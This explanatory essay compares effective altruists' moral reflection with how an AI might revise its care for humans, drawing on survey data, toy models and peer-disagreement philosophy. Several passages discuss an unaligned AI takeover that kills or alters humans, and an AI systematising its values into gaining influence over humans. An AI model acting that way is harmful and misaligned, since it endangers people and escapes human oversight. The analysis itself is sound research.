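# Effective altruism's collective moral reflection compared with an AI reflecting on its own values

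## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and who act on what they find. The community formed between about 2009 and 2012. The *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a scholarly assessment of a 2023 collection of critical essays, traces its roots to the mid-2000s and to GiveWell and Giving What We Can, two organisations that focused on people alive today. Animal Charity Evaluators, which focuses on non-human animals, followed in 2012. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes it as both a research field and a practical effort. It argues that the research matters because some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources.

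In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill (2019), a philosopher who helped found the movement, sets out to design a definition that fits what self-described effective altruists do and is useful to the public. He defines effective altruism as the careful search for ways to do as much good as possible with a given amount of resources, together with the attempt to put the findings to use. "Good" here tentatively means well-being, with everyone's counting equally. The definition sets no amount that anyone must give. It also does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being overall.

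Effective altruism comes up in debates about artificial intelligence as a possible precedent for how an AI's values might change. Some people expect an AI trained on human data to care weakly about humans, meaning that it would have a real preference for their welfare, but one much weaker than its other aims. A capable AI might then examine its own values and revise them in response to arguments, new facts and conflicts among those values. This reflection could strengthen its care for humans or eliminate it. Effective altruists seem to have turned a mild concern for strangers into a strong commitment through reflection, so their history is an obvious place to look for evidence.

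Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an everyday example of reflection in the essay *On caring* (2014). Shortly after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, someone with a clipboard asks Daniel, a student, for money to clean oiled birds. Daniel pictures one bird at his feet and finds that he would gladly spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for someone else to. He checks whether he feels this only because he imagined the bird in front of him, and decides that he does not. But the spill oiled many thousands of birds, and Daniel knows that his feelings hardly register the difference between a large number and a very large one, so he multiplies and finds that the birds are worth at least two months of hard work to him, or $50,000. Then he thinks about factory farming, poverty, war and the future of humanity, and concludes that his concern for them would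 justify more money and time than he will ever have.

Daniel found a conflict between his judgement about one bird and his near-indifference to many, and he settled it in favour of his judgement about the one bird. No new feeling came in at any step. Oddly, after discovering that he cared more about the birds than he had thought, he went from being willing to spend $3 on them to giving them nothing, because people are starving and the money is more urgently needed elsewhere.

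Consistency alone did not force Daniel to care more, either. Wei Dai's post "Shut Up and Divide?", which Dai revisits in *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022), argues that the calculation can also be done in reverse. One can start from how little one feels for billions of strangers, divide by their number, and conclude that a single stranger deserves almost nothing. Dai does not recommend dividing, only being less sure about multiplying. One commenter replied that the two directions are not really symmetrical, because the commenter often does not want to help strangers but wants to want to, and has no matching wish to be more callous. If that is right, a desire about which desires to have was guiding the reflection before any arithmetic began. An AI that cares only weakly about others may or may not have such a desire.

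### The dispute between Christiano and Soares

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, debated this with Soares in a long online exchange in 2023. Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and about their getting what they want. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth. In his view, they kill cows to get something they want, but would not do it for arbitrarily slight reasons. As Christiano read them, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky put about a 90% chance on an AI's kindness being below one trillionth, and perhaps exactly zero. He finds that confidence hard to understand, because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would by his estimate spend over a million times that share.

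He also gives reasons beyond the single case. Tiny amounts of kindness take almost no resources, so evolution and training have little tendency to remove them. A mind with messy preferences has many loosely related parts, any of which could be kind. AIs also learn by imitating humans, and developers reward them for treating humans well.

The quantities matter because an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. Commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He equates a trillionth of humanity's present resources with $100 a year, which makes a billionth $100,000. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for human survival could decide the outcome. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not to kill billions of people, chiefly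 because AIs at war with one another, or with humans, might be unable to risk even a short delay.

Christiano's measure counts what an agent spends on helping the weak but not what it spends in ways that harm them. Humans spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for human welfare and a thousandth for projects that ruin human welfare would pass his test and still be a disaster.

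Soares grants that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying weak agents in exactly the right way, people now alive might well have an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI would do it in exactly the right way, because human preferences are muddled and still changing, and there are many ways to serve them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several. An AI might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including someone's wish for the species to end. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Small preferences can also affect how other preferences are satisfied. An AI that liked having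 humans around might alter them, much as humans who love nature would probably still remove its parasites if they could.

Christiano thinks this makes the target look narrower than it is. Most people who saw that a creature hated their help would try another kind of help or leave it alone. Respecting someone's autonomy does not require working out what they would want after centuries of growing wiser. In response, Soares shifted his view a little, and came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them to its taste instead of killing them. He did not accept that this would be a good outcome.

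### Why a small weight need not buy a small share

Up to this point "caring a little" has meant two things at once: giving someone's welfare a small weight, and giving them a small share of resources. A toy calculation pulls the two apart. An agent has one unit of resources to divide. It gives a share x to a weak party and keeps 1 − x for its other aims, and w is the weight it puts on the weak party. Suppose the agent maximises

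w·ln(x) + (1 − w)·ln(1 − x).

The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Doubling a tiny share adds as much value as doubling a large one, so the first small amounts matter a lot. At the best split, the gain from giving slightly more, w/x, equals the loss from keeping slightly less, (1 − w)/(1 − x), so x = w.

Suppose w is one billionth. If the weak party has only a trillionth of the resources, each additional unit the agent gives it gains the agent 1,000 units of value and loses it about 1, so the agent gives more. If the weak party has a millionth, each additional unit gains the agent only a thousandth of a unit of value and still loses it about 1, so the agent has given too much. The gain and loss balance when the weak party has one billionth of the resources.

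Now suppose the agent maximises

w·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x)

instead. This equals (1 − w) − (1 − 2w)·x. As long as w is below one half, every increase in x makes the total smaller, and the best x is zero. With w at one billionth, each unit given away brings in 0.000000001 and costs 0.999999999. The first crumb is as bad a bargain as the last, so the weak party gets nothing. It would get nothing at a weight of 0.49 either, and everything at 0.51.

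Christiano's informal account of kindness covers both the share an agent would spend and the weight it gives to the kind part of its preferences. He also suggests picturing the agent as an economy of smaller agents and asking what fraction of them are kind. All three measures agree for the logarithmic agent. Its formula is equivalent to a standard bargaining model, in which a kind faction with a billionth of the bargaining power gets a billionth of the goods. In the linear agent, the kind faction has the same weight but gets nothing.

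The linear case is less bleak if the agent values human survival itself, not just resources in human hands. Suppose survival requires a fixed share c of all resources and is worth w to the agent. The agent then spares humanity whenever w is greater than (1 − w)·c, or roughly whenever w is greater than c if both are small. If w is one billionth and c is a trillionth, the lower end of Christiano's range, the agent values survival about a thousand times as much as the resources it requires. If c is a billionth, the upper end, the two values are roughly equal. Something like this calculation lies behind his view that tiny preferences could decide whether humanity survives, though the agent would give humanity only the minimum resources needed for survival.

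The If Anyone Builds It supplement draws a related distinction. An AI could hold the full set of human values but give them little weight, acting on them once its other wants were satisfied. Or it could hold only fragments of those values. Yudkowsky and Soares think people imagine the first case when they should expect the second.

### Weight, form and object

Care therefore has at least three features that reflection can change separately. Its weight, the w in the formulas, is how much it counts. Its form is how the agent trades it against other aims, whether with diminishing returns, linearly, or for a fixed amount of those aims. Its object is whom the agent cares about.

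Daniel intuitively applied steeply diminishing returns to birds. His reasoning changed the form to a straight line, on which the thousandth bird counts as much as the first. For someone whose strongest aims already include the good of others, this change makes concern grow. In an agent whose main aims lie elsewhere, the same change could be fatal to the weak party even if the weight did not fall, because it leads from the first formula to the second.

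Changes of object can do as much damage. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) compares utilitarianism with Clippy, an imagined AI whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith observes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, also have a use for everybody's atoms, because human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently and the same matter could go into something that produces more. Such an agent gives weight only to welfare, and none to the particular people who exist. Niceness, in Carlsmith's sense, means giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right, so that their not wanting to die is already a reason against killing them. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose one passion is filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal neighbour leaves them to it, even if the metal could do more good elsewhere. Form matters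 here too, because the neighbour does not reconsider each time a slightly better use for the metal turns up.

### The hopeful analogy and the four checks

The hopeful analogy is that ordinary people care mildly about strangers, some of them came to care a great deal through reflection, and an AI that starts with mild concern might do the same. Here, "amplification" means that reflection gives care more weight.

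Effective altruists may have started with far more concern for the weak and distant to amplify than the billionths and trillionths in dispute for AIs. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert (2024) reports that donations in the United States total $500 billion a year, about 2% of gross domestic product, and that 23% of Americans volunteer. Two per cent is 20,000 times Christiano's millionth. Much of the money goes to the donors' own churches, schools and towns, so the figure overstates concern for the weak and distant. But if only a hundredth of it reached them, that would still be 0.02% of gross domestic product, or 200 times a millionth.

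It is also unsettled whether reasoning caused the amplification. Psychologists often treat empathy and reasoning as rival routes to a wide moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person takes into account. Law (2026) examined differences in both capacities across exceptionally altruistic groups, including 119 effective altruists. The movement's survey data are the relevant evidence on how much members' values changed.

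Even if reflection did the work, effective altruists did not reflect in isolation. A check is anything outside a line of reasoning that can correct it, slow it or keep people from acting on it. Critics of the analogy can point to four that an AI might lack:

- Peer disagreement. A peer is someone about as well informed and as capable on a question as oneself, so a peer's different answer is a sign that somebody has made a mistake.
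- Public criticism, often from people who reject the movement's premises and have no stake in its conclusions.
- Reputational cost. Members who follow an argument somewhere repugnant can lose donors, colleagues and friends.
- Limited time and attention. People have jobs and families and need to sleep, and they drop many arguments half-finished.

Peers and critics can show that a conclusion is wrong. Fear for one's reputation can stop people from acting on a conclusion whether it is right or wrong, and a lack of time mostly delays action. An AI reflecting alone would have no peers unless someone supplied them. If it ran as many copies with the same trained weights, it would have many peers, but they would all be liable to the same errors.

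It is unclear whether removing the checks favours the optimist or the pessimist. If critics and busy lives limited effective altruists' concern, an AI with neither might go further than they did. If the approval of fellow members increased that concern, an AI without fellow members might never develop it. The checks may also have kept effective altruists' concern tied to actual people as it grew, in which case an AI without those checks could come to care intensely about something that no living person would recognise as themselves.

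Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the movement with a reflecting AI that covers all four checks, though people have made relevant arguments for other purposes. *The Happiness Maximizer* makes a comparison in the opposite direction, describing the movement itself as a runaway maximiser whose logic led from mosquito nets to AI risk and the far future. Soares comes close to the full comparison in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He describes a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a small doubt about it, and who reforms after reflecting on that doubt. An AI, Soares suggests, might notice that its niceness extends only to humans it can see, much as people's urge to rescue a drowning child depends on the setting, and might resolve the inconsistency by discarding the niceness. The drowning child is the philosopher Peter Singer's example and one of the movement's founding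 arguments, but Soares does not consider what the movement's own experience suggests.

Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI risk, comes closest to making this comparison. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example, and a widening moral circle is a milder one. How far the process goes depends on how much the agent values simplicity over keeping its existing values. Ngo then applies the idea to AIs. An AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might systematise these into benevolence towards other agents, while one that values emotional connection with humans and looking trustworthy might systematise them into gaining influence over humans. Ngo also warns against relying too heavily on the human cases, because people feel a strong urge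 to systematise their morals but hardly any to systematise their taste in food, and AIs may feel less of it than people do. The essay deals with individual minds and barely covers the peers, critics and reputations that surrounded effective altruists while they reasoned.

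## How far did reflection take effective altruists?

Some effective altruists began with mild concern for strangers and reasoned their way to a commitment that overrode their other aims. The hopeful analogy assumes this is typical, but most members do not fit that description. Many of them changed their minds about whom to help, but far fewer began giving away much more of their own money.

### The argument that drew people in

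Peter Singer set out the movement's best-known argument in a 1972 essay on famine. He imagines someone walking past a shallow pond who sees a small child drowning. Wading in would ruin the passer-by's clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that they should save the child. Singer draws from this the principle that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The principle makes no exception for distance, or for the presence of others who could help but don't, so it also applies to a child abroad whom a donation would save from a fatal disease.

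Readers already care a great deal about the child in the pond. Singer's argument extends that concern to more people and also gives it more weight against the reader's own interests. If ten children abroad are dying, paying to save one doesn't weaken the claims of the other nine, so under his principle the donor must keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparably important. Singer also offers a weaker principle, which lets the donor stop once giving more would mean sacrificing anything morally significant, but even that would require far more than most people give. No later step in the movement's reasoning sets the welfare of strangers so directly against the reasoner's own comfort.

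Comparing charities by cost-effectiveness came next. Since MacAskill's definition sets no amount to give, a person can accept this whole step and give no more than before. Whether the step makes people give more depends on the form of their care, and the two toy agents from the previous section show how. Let k be the good a charity does per dollar, with an ordinary charity at 1. The agent with diminishing returns now maximises

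w·ln(kx) + (1 − w)·ln(1 − x).

Since ln(kx) equals ln(k) + ln(x), k only adds a constant, and the best share is still x = w. This agent switches to the better charity and gives it exactly what it gave the old one. The linear agent maximises

w·k·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x)

and gives everything away as soon as k is greater than (1 − w)/w. If w is 1%, that threshold is 99. An ordinary charity gets nothing from this agent, and a charity 100 times as good gets all it has. An observer would see a dramatic conversion, although w never moved.

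Extending concern to animals changes whom effective altruists try to help. Singer holds that equal suffering matters equally, whatever the species. A donor who accepts this and moves $1,000 from mosquito nets to a campaign against battery cages cares about more kinds of creature but spends no more on others than before.

Including future people changes the object of moral concern again, and the effect depends on the form of that concern. If people born centuries from now count as much as people alive today, and the billionth of them counts as much as the first, then they can outweigh everyone now living because there could be so many of them. Someone who accepts the first premise but thinks each additional person counts for much less than the one before will not reach that conclusion. Longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most, is one reason to work on the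 risks of AI, but anyone who expects AI to kill people alive today can reach the same priority without widening whom they care about.

Singer likewise told the Associated Press that the movement started with extreme poverty and broadened to include animal welfare (*Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement to new donors*, 2026). He described AI safety as one part of the movement, but not the majority of it.

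### Whom members wanted to help

Most of the evidence on members' priorities comes from the EA Survey, which people who consider themselves effective altruists fill in voluntarily. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has analysed it for most of the survey's history. In the questions about causes, respondents say how the movement should divide its resources, so someone who donates nothing can give the same answers as someone who donates half their income. The answers are therefore evidence of which causes members care about, but show almost nothing about how strongly they care.

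In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question had changed their main cause since joining. Of the 784 who described their earlier cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change, the next most common. When they had to pick one broad cause, just over half of the switchers now favoured the long-term future. Switching was much more common among respondents who chose the long-term future (55%) than among those who chose global poverty (16%).

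About a quarter of all respondents (42% × 57%) had probably left global poverty for another cause. That is a lot of change for a group whose average member had joined three or four years earlier. Still, 58% had not switched causes, and nearly half of those who put the long-term future first had done so since they joined.

These figures depend on people's memories of what they used to think. Hurford and Barnett (2017) had something better. They used encrypted email addresses to match 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, and compared each person's two sets of answers. Converted from percentages into people, the changes look like this:

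| Rating of the cause | Raised it to this level | Dropped it from this level |
|---|---|---|
| AI: top or near-top priority | 36 | 7 |
| AI: top priority | 24 | 13 |
| Global poverty: top or near-top priority | 9 | 17 |
| Global poverty: top priority | 11 | 35 |

If people who changed their minds about AI had been equally likely to go either way, a split as lopsided as 36 to 7 would occur less than once in 100,000 times. The 17-to-9 split on poverty would occur about one time in six, so it could easily be noise, but the 35-to-11 split is unlikely to be. Most people who stopped rating poverty as the top cause still seem to have kept it near the top rather than abandoned it. Hurford and Barnett also found a net shift towards animal welfare and a net loss of 13 people for politics.

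The later surveys are larger but do not follow individuals in this way. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) summarises the 2024 results, from about 1,850 respondents. AI risk and global health tied for first, with around 70% rating each a top or near-top priority. Only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare had risen steadily since those causes first appeared in the survey, and animal welfare had reached the leading group. Respondents' self-reported engagement with the movement predicted their priorities far better than demographics did. On average, respondents would have given about 37% of the movement's resources to people alive now, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Among highly engaged respondents, the shares were 30%, 39% and 26%.

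So effective altruists did not abandon their earlier concerns when they took on new ones. An even split in average support could come from moderate people or from fanatics on opposite sides. But Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* reports that in 2022 about a quarter of roughly 3,000 respondents gave their highest rating to both a longtermist cause and a near-term one, which suggests that many members were content to hold several concerns at once.

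Elsey and Moss also asked respondents whether they endorsed being roughly risk-neutral, even if it raised the odds of having no impact at all, and 37% agreed while 41% disagreed. Risk neutrality treats a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people as being as good as saving ten for certain, which is how a linear agent reasons. Yet 66% were comfortable with supporting unlikely but high-impact projects. After years of exposure to the same arguments, members were still split into two camps on longtermism, with 46% agreeing that effects on the very long-term future matter most and 37% disagreeing.

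When members change causes, their values can also seem to have changed more than they did. Ballan notes that average agreement with the movement's philosophical ideas changed very little between 2022 and 2024, while the priority given to AI risk kept rising. AI systems improved enormously in those two years, and the public noticed. A member who gave AI risk a higher priority in 2023 may have learned something about the world without changing any of their values. Animal welfare is similar in that people who believed ants can feel pain tended to give animals a higher priority, and whether ants feel pain is a question of fact, though a hard one.

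### What members gave

Donations are better evidence of how much weight members give their moral views, because donors could have spent the money on something else. The typical member gives little. Rethink Priorities' *Donations* uses the 2020 survey to report gifts made in 2019. Of 2,056 respondents, 69% answered the question about donations. The median gift was $528, and the median share of income was 2.14%. Of those who answered, 19.9% gave at least a tenth of their income.

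Americans as a whole give the equivalent of about 2% of gross domestic product, according to the Schubert figure in the previous section. That national total is not strictly comparable with the figure for effective altruists, which is a median share of personal income. Still, the typical effective altruist was giving about as large a share as Americans overall, whose moral views effective altruists are supposed to have moved beyond. Effective altruists differed in where they gave. Global poverty charities drew more of their gifts than any other category, and few of those gifts can have gone to the donor's own church or school.

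Many members were students at the time and had little to give, but giving was modest even among non-students. Among full-time workers who were not students and earned more than $10,000, the median donation was 2.92% of income for 2019, and 23.9% gave a tenth or more. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found a median of 3.7% for 2017 among full-time workers who were not students.

Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge at least 10% of their income, but respondents to the 2018 survey who said they had taken the pledge gave a median of 7.22%. Some of them were students or had only just signed up, and the median was still about three times what the typical respondent gave a couple of years later. Only 24% of respondents were giving as much as they wanted to, while 57% said their finances kept them from giving more and 17% gave another reason, sometimes a spouse or partner. People outside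 the movement also commonly fall short of their moral judgements, so this gap is weak evidence that members did not mean what they said.

Newer figures come from Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*. Whitfield separated two things that the organisation had previously lumped together: how many pledgers record any donation in a given year, and how much those people give. The first falls quickly. The curve Whitfield fitted for the share who record a donation t years after pledging is

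P(t) = 0.278 + 0.316 × 0.52^t.

It starts at 59% and falls to 44% after one year, 36% after two, and 29% by the fifth year, which is close to its lowest level.

Pledgers do not have to record their gifts, so part of this could be due to unrecorded giving. To check, Whitfield followed up with people who had recorded nothing for 2023 and had not answered a first survey. None of those who reported a definite figure had donated to highly effective charities that year. Most still meant to give later or said they lacked the income. If this follow-up group is representative of the people who never replied, only about 40% of active pledgers gave to such charities in 2023. The group was small, and its members were probably keener than those who never replied.

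Recent pledgers who keep recording gifts give an average of about $8,500 a year, and that average has barely fallen since they signed. Those who pledged between 2009 and 2012 did increase their giving over time, though the data are noisy. Rethink Priorities found in 2018 that the median share of income donated rose with years in the movement, but that could be because less generous people left. Whitfield's figures for recent pledgers come closer to tracking the same people over time, and they show little sign that commitment keeps growing after the pledge.

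Singer's principle doesn't limit giving to a tenth of income, but the donors mostly stopped there. The 2018 data show a visible bump in the number of people giving around 10%, which is both the pledge's threshold and the traditional religious tithe. These donors resemble the toy agent with diminishing returns and a w of 0.1. They set aside a fixed share for others, and discovering a better charity changes where it goes but not its size. They may allocate that share as strictly as any linear maximiser would. Reflection seems to have changed how they divide their giving among charities, while the total stayed roughly where convention had set it.

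### The minority who went much further

The original story describes some people well, though averages obscure them. In 2017, a tenth of full-time workers who were not students gave more than 14.5% of their income. The total amount given is far more concentrated. In the 2020 survey, 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the $10.7 million that respondents reported, and in 2018, 0.7% gave 57%. These shares mostly reflect wealth, though, and a very large gift can be a smaller sacrifice for a very rich person than $500 is for a student.

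*Empirical data on value drift* describes a more useful, though informal, sample of Savoie's acquaintances in the movement, grouped by how much they were sacrificing. Sixteen were donating half their income or doing something Savoie judged equivalent, and 22 were at about the level of the 10% pledge. Five years later, nine of the sixteen were still at the higher level, and eight of the 22 were still at the lower one. Most of those who had drifted had once been very confident that they would not. Of the seven who drifted from the more committed group, most dropped only to 10%, by Savoie's rough recollection.

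Other members changed their jobs. Of the 1,570 respondents who described their career in 2020, 130 worked for nonprofit organisations within the movement. Another 237 were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate from the salary. It is hard to tell how much people sacrifice by changing careers. Someone who leaves banking to research pandemics may give up more income in a year than a pledger donates in ten, and the donation figures don't include that loss. Some people may also enjoy the new work more. Rethink Priorities found that members in research roles earned less and donated less than others.

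In *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (2020), Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counted about 500 people as highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated. Todd treated a wider group of about 2,000 as comparable in engagement to staff at the movement's organisations. The strongest case for amplification rests on a committed core of roughly this size.

### Selection, departure, company and money

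None of this yet shows that reasoning made effective altruists care more about strangers. They may have already cared unusually much and looked for a movement that agreed with them, in which case the movement organised their concern without creating it.

In a supplement to the survey in the winter of 2023–24, Elsey and Moss asked about 600 people what had drawn them to the movement. Most said that its abstract ideas had mattered more than the specific causes. Elsey and Moss also asked whether respondents would have joined if the movement had paid little attention to the cause that most interested them at the time. Of the respondents, 57% thought it at least probable that they would have, and 32% thought they probably would not. Those who would have joined anyway seem to have already liked the principles when they arrived and changed cause later. The 32% look more like people who already had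 a cause and found allies for it.

Whitfield tried to measure how much of the money was due to selection by asking pledgers what they would have given if they had never come across Giving What We Can. The best estimate is that the organisation caused about a third of pledge donations, with 37% for ordinary pledgers and 14% for the largest donors. Whitfield concedes that people are bad at imagining this, and the estimate also assumes that the organisation had half as much influence on pledgers who did not answer. Still, by the donors' own account, most of the money would have gone to good causes without the pledge. Reflection may have caused more than a third of the giving, because the estimate counts a donor who read Singer at 17 and would have given without any organisation as uninfluenced, even though an argument may have changed that person's life.

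People who disagreed may also have left, which would change the movement's average view without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 people join, 60 for global poverty and 40 for AI, and none reconsiders. If half of the first group and a quarter of the second leave over five years, 30 of each remain. The share favouring AI has risen from 40% to 50%, which would look like the result of reflection in a survey of those who stayed.

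The overall loss in that example is realistic. In *EA Survey 2018 Series: How Long Do EAs Stay in EA?*, Hurford estimated that about 60% of members were still involved after four or five years. The estimate compares the number of people who took early surveys with the number in 2018 who remembered joining by then. Rates differ greatly between groups. Todd found that about ten of the 69 people at a 2014 weekend retreat, or 14%, had dropped out six years later, compared with one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff.

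It is harder to show that disagreement drove people out. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, from after the collapse of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, found that 39% of respondents had become less engaged over the past year and 29% had become more engaged. Among those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 22% named the movement's choice of causes as a very important one, and 16% named too much focus on AI and the long-term future. Hurford guesses that people generally leave because they graduate, move, have children or take up something else. Savoie found no consistent cause among those who drifted away, though changes such as starting work, moving or having children were a large factor for many. If Hurford is right, much of the lost commitment faded without any argument against it.

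Hurford and Barnett followed 184 people who stayed in the movement, so departures cannot explain changes in that group's priorities. Within two years, 36 of them had moved AI into their top ranks. But only 16% of people who gave an email address in 2015 appeared with the same address in 2017. The rest had left, skipped the survey or changed their email, so the group would exclude anyone who left because they found the case for AI risk absurd. The results therefore show that individuals changed their priorities, but probably exaggerate how persuasive the arguments were to everyone who heard them.

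People's priorities also varied with the groups they belonged to. In the 2019 data, the odds of making AI risk a top priority were about 2.5 times as high for members of LessWrong, an online forum where people had long discussed AI risk, as for similar respondents who were not members. People who belonged to none of the movement's main groups leaned towards poverty and climate change. Todd guesses that friends and colleagues in the movement do more than anything else to keep people in it. Conformity would produce all of these patterns, but so would hearing good arguments, since members of these groups hear more of them. Rethink Priorities also warns that its statistical models, which included group membership and other questionnaire answers, explained only 2% to 15% of the differences in people's priorities.

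Ballan reports a pattern that is mild evidence against pure conformity. Respondents who accepted longtermism, risk neutrality and the future importance of digital minds gave AI risk a higher priority than others did, but they rated biosecurity and nuclear security about as highly as others did. The movement usually groups all three causes together as dangers to humanity's future, so someone who was merely adopting the movement's views would have had reason to rate them all higher. Respondents' priorities instead followed the particular premises they accepted, though people can also adopt a premise afterwards to justify a conclusion they already like.

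Funding could also have influenced members' opinions. Grants bring more people into a cause by creating jobs, and people seldom conclude that their own work is unimportant. Todd thought higher salaries had helped the movement keep people. But funding shrank after 2021, and ratings for AI risk and animal welfare kept rising while those for several other causes fell. Elsey and Moss also found that the allocations respondents wanted differed from an estimate of actual spending in 2019, with less for global health and more for both AI and animals. However, funding for AI may not have shrunk, and the overall decline did not last. By late 2026, the Associated Press was reporting a resurgence in the movement, driven by expectations of new donations from wealth made in AI.

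### How much amplification remains

The evidence that effective altruists changed what they cared about holds up reasonably well against these alternative explanations. Selection and departures probably inflated the change measured in the surveys, and some of it was a change in beliefs about AI rather than in concern. But two separate methods both show that many individuals reordered the causes they cared about, moving toward those the movement's arguments favored.

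The change in the weight of members' care can only be estimated crudely. The mean share of income they donated in 2019 was 9.4%, far above the median because a minority gave so much. If they would otherwise have given 2%, like Americans in general, the average weight of their care rose almost fivefold. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that future members began no kinder than anyone else, and because a few people giving from savings can inflate the mean. If two-thirds of their giving would have happened anyway, as Whitfield's pledgers estimated of theirs, the share rose from about 6.3% to 9.4%, an increase of half. That estimate may be too low, because it credits reflection only with the giving that one organisation caused.

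Nobody seems to have tracked the same people's giving from before they met the arguments to years afterwards, so the true figure could lie outside this range. Most of the rise came from the roughly one-fifth of members who gave at least a tenth of their income, and from an overlapping group who changed careers. The median respondent gave 2.14% of their income, so in their case there is almost no rise to explain.

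## What does disagreement among peers correct, and could an AI have peers?

The most committed effective altruists reasoned among friends and colleagues in the movement. A member who reached a strange conclusion about animals or the far future would soon meet someone equally well informed who rejected it. Philosophers have long argued over how much such disagreement should change a person's mind.

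### Why a peer's disagreement is evidence

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One does the sum in their head and is confident that each person owes $43. Another is just as confident that the share is $45. Over years of dinners the two have been right equally often when they disagreed, and neither is more tired than usual or has drunk more wine. Christensen concludes that the first friend should now think $43 and $45 about equally likely.

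The second friend's answer shows that at least one of them has made a mistake, though it adds no information about the prices on the bill. Nothing in their histories suggests who is wrong. Before the meal, both would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. They also knew then that each would find their own sum convincing, so finding it convincing now is no reason to change that answer.

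The equal weight view applies this reasoning to disagreements in general. Suppose two members of the movement read the same studies on whether shrimp feel pain, and are equally good at judging the evidence. One ends up 90% confident that shrimp do, and the other 30%. On the equal weight view, both should move to the midpoint, 60%.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends giving a peer's judgement the same weight as one's own by asking what would happen if people favoured their own. Two friends judge a long series of horse races. Suppose one of them may reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that friend could be more than 99.9% sure of having the better record, without learning who won any of the races. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that the friend should have stayed at 50% each time.

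Equal weight doesn't always mean splitting the difference. Elga bases the weight on the chance a person would have given themselves, before thinking the question through, of being right if a disagreement of that kind arose. If the friend at dinner announces that everyone owes $450, more than the whole bill, that chance is high, and Christensen agrees that there is little reason to change one's answer. Splitting the difference also assumes shared evidence. If the two readers had both started at 0.5 and read separate, independent studies, they should multiply their odds. Nine to one times three to seven is 27 to 7, a credence of about 0.79.

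In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have reacted to it. In one of his cases, two people hold credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, although one reasoned well and the other badly. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but both people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, they become reasonable by settling on 0.8. Kelly thinks the quality of the reasoning must count too. If the shrimp studies support 0.9, the reader who saw that should come down somewhat, but not all the way to 0.6.

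People who have reasoned well can't always tell that they have. Christensen describes a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She must have someone check the dose, even if she is in the other 1%. Kelly accepts much of this. He gives the example of a mathematician with a sound proof, who ought to become less confident in it if every colleague independently judges it to be flawed. As the number of independent peers grows, Kelly's view and the equal weight view lead to nearly the same conclusion. They differ most when there are few peers, or when the peers' opinions are not independent.

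Elga later found a different weakness in the equal weight view. If people who hold it meet a peer who agrees with Kelly, they seem bound to become less confident in the equal weight view itself, and then they can't follow it consistently. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) therefore exempts views about disagreement from the rule. A group of reflecting AIs would have the same problem, since its members would need a way to settle disputes that they did not reopen in every dispute.

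### What a peer can correct about values

Disagreement is evidence of error only where there is something to get wrong. Whether shrimp feel pain is a question of fact, and whether a principle implies that a person should give away most of their income is more or less one too. But suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of one billionth and meets another AI that gives it a thousandth. Their disagreement is evidence of error only if there is a correct weight, or if the first AI is trying to work out what it would value after more thought and regards the second as a good guide to that.

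Even if an AI has no interest in moral truth, a peer can still help it by pointing out options. Soares's imagined AI discards its niceness because it covers only humans the AI can see. A peer could point out that extending the niceness to everyone would remove the inconsistency just as well. The AI might still discard its niceness, but it would have compared both options first.

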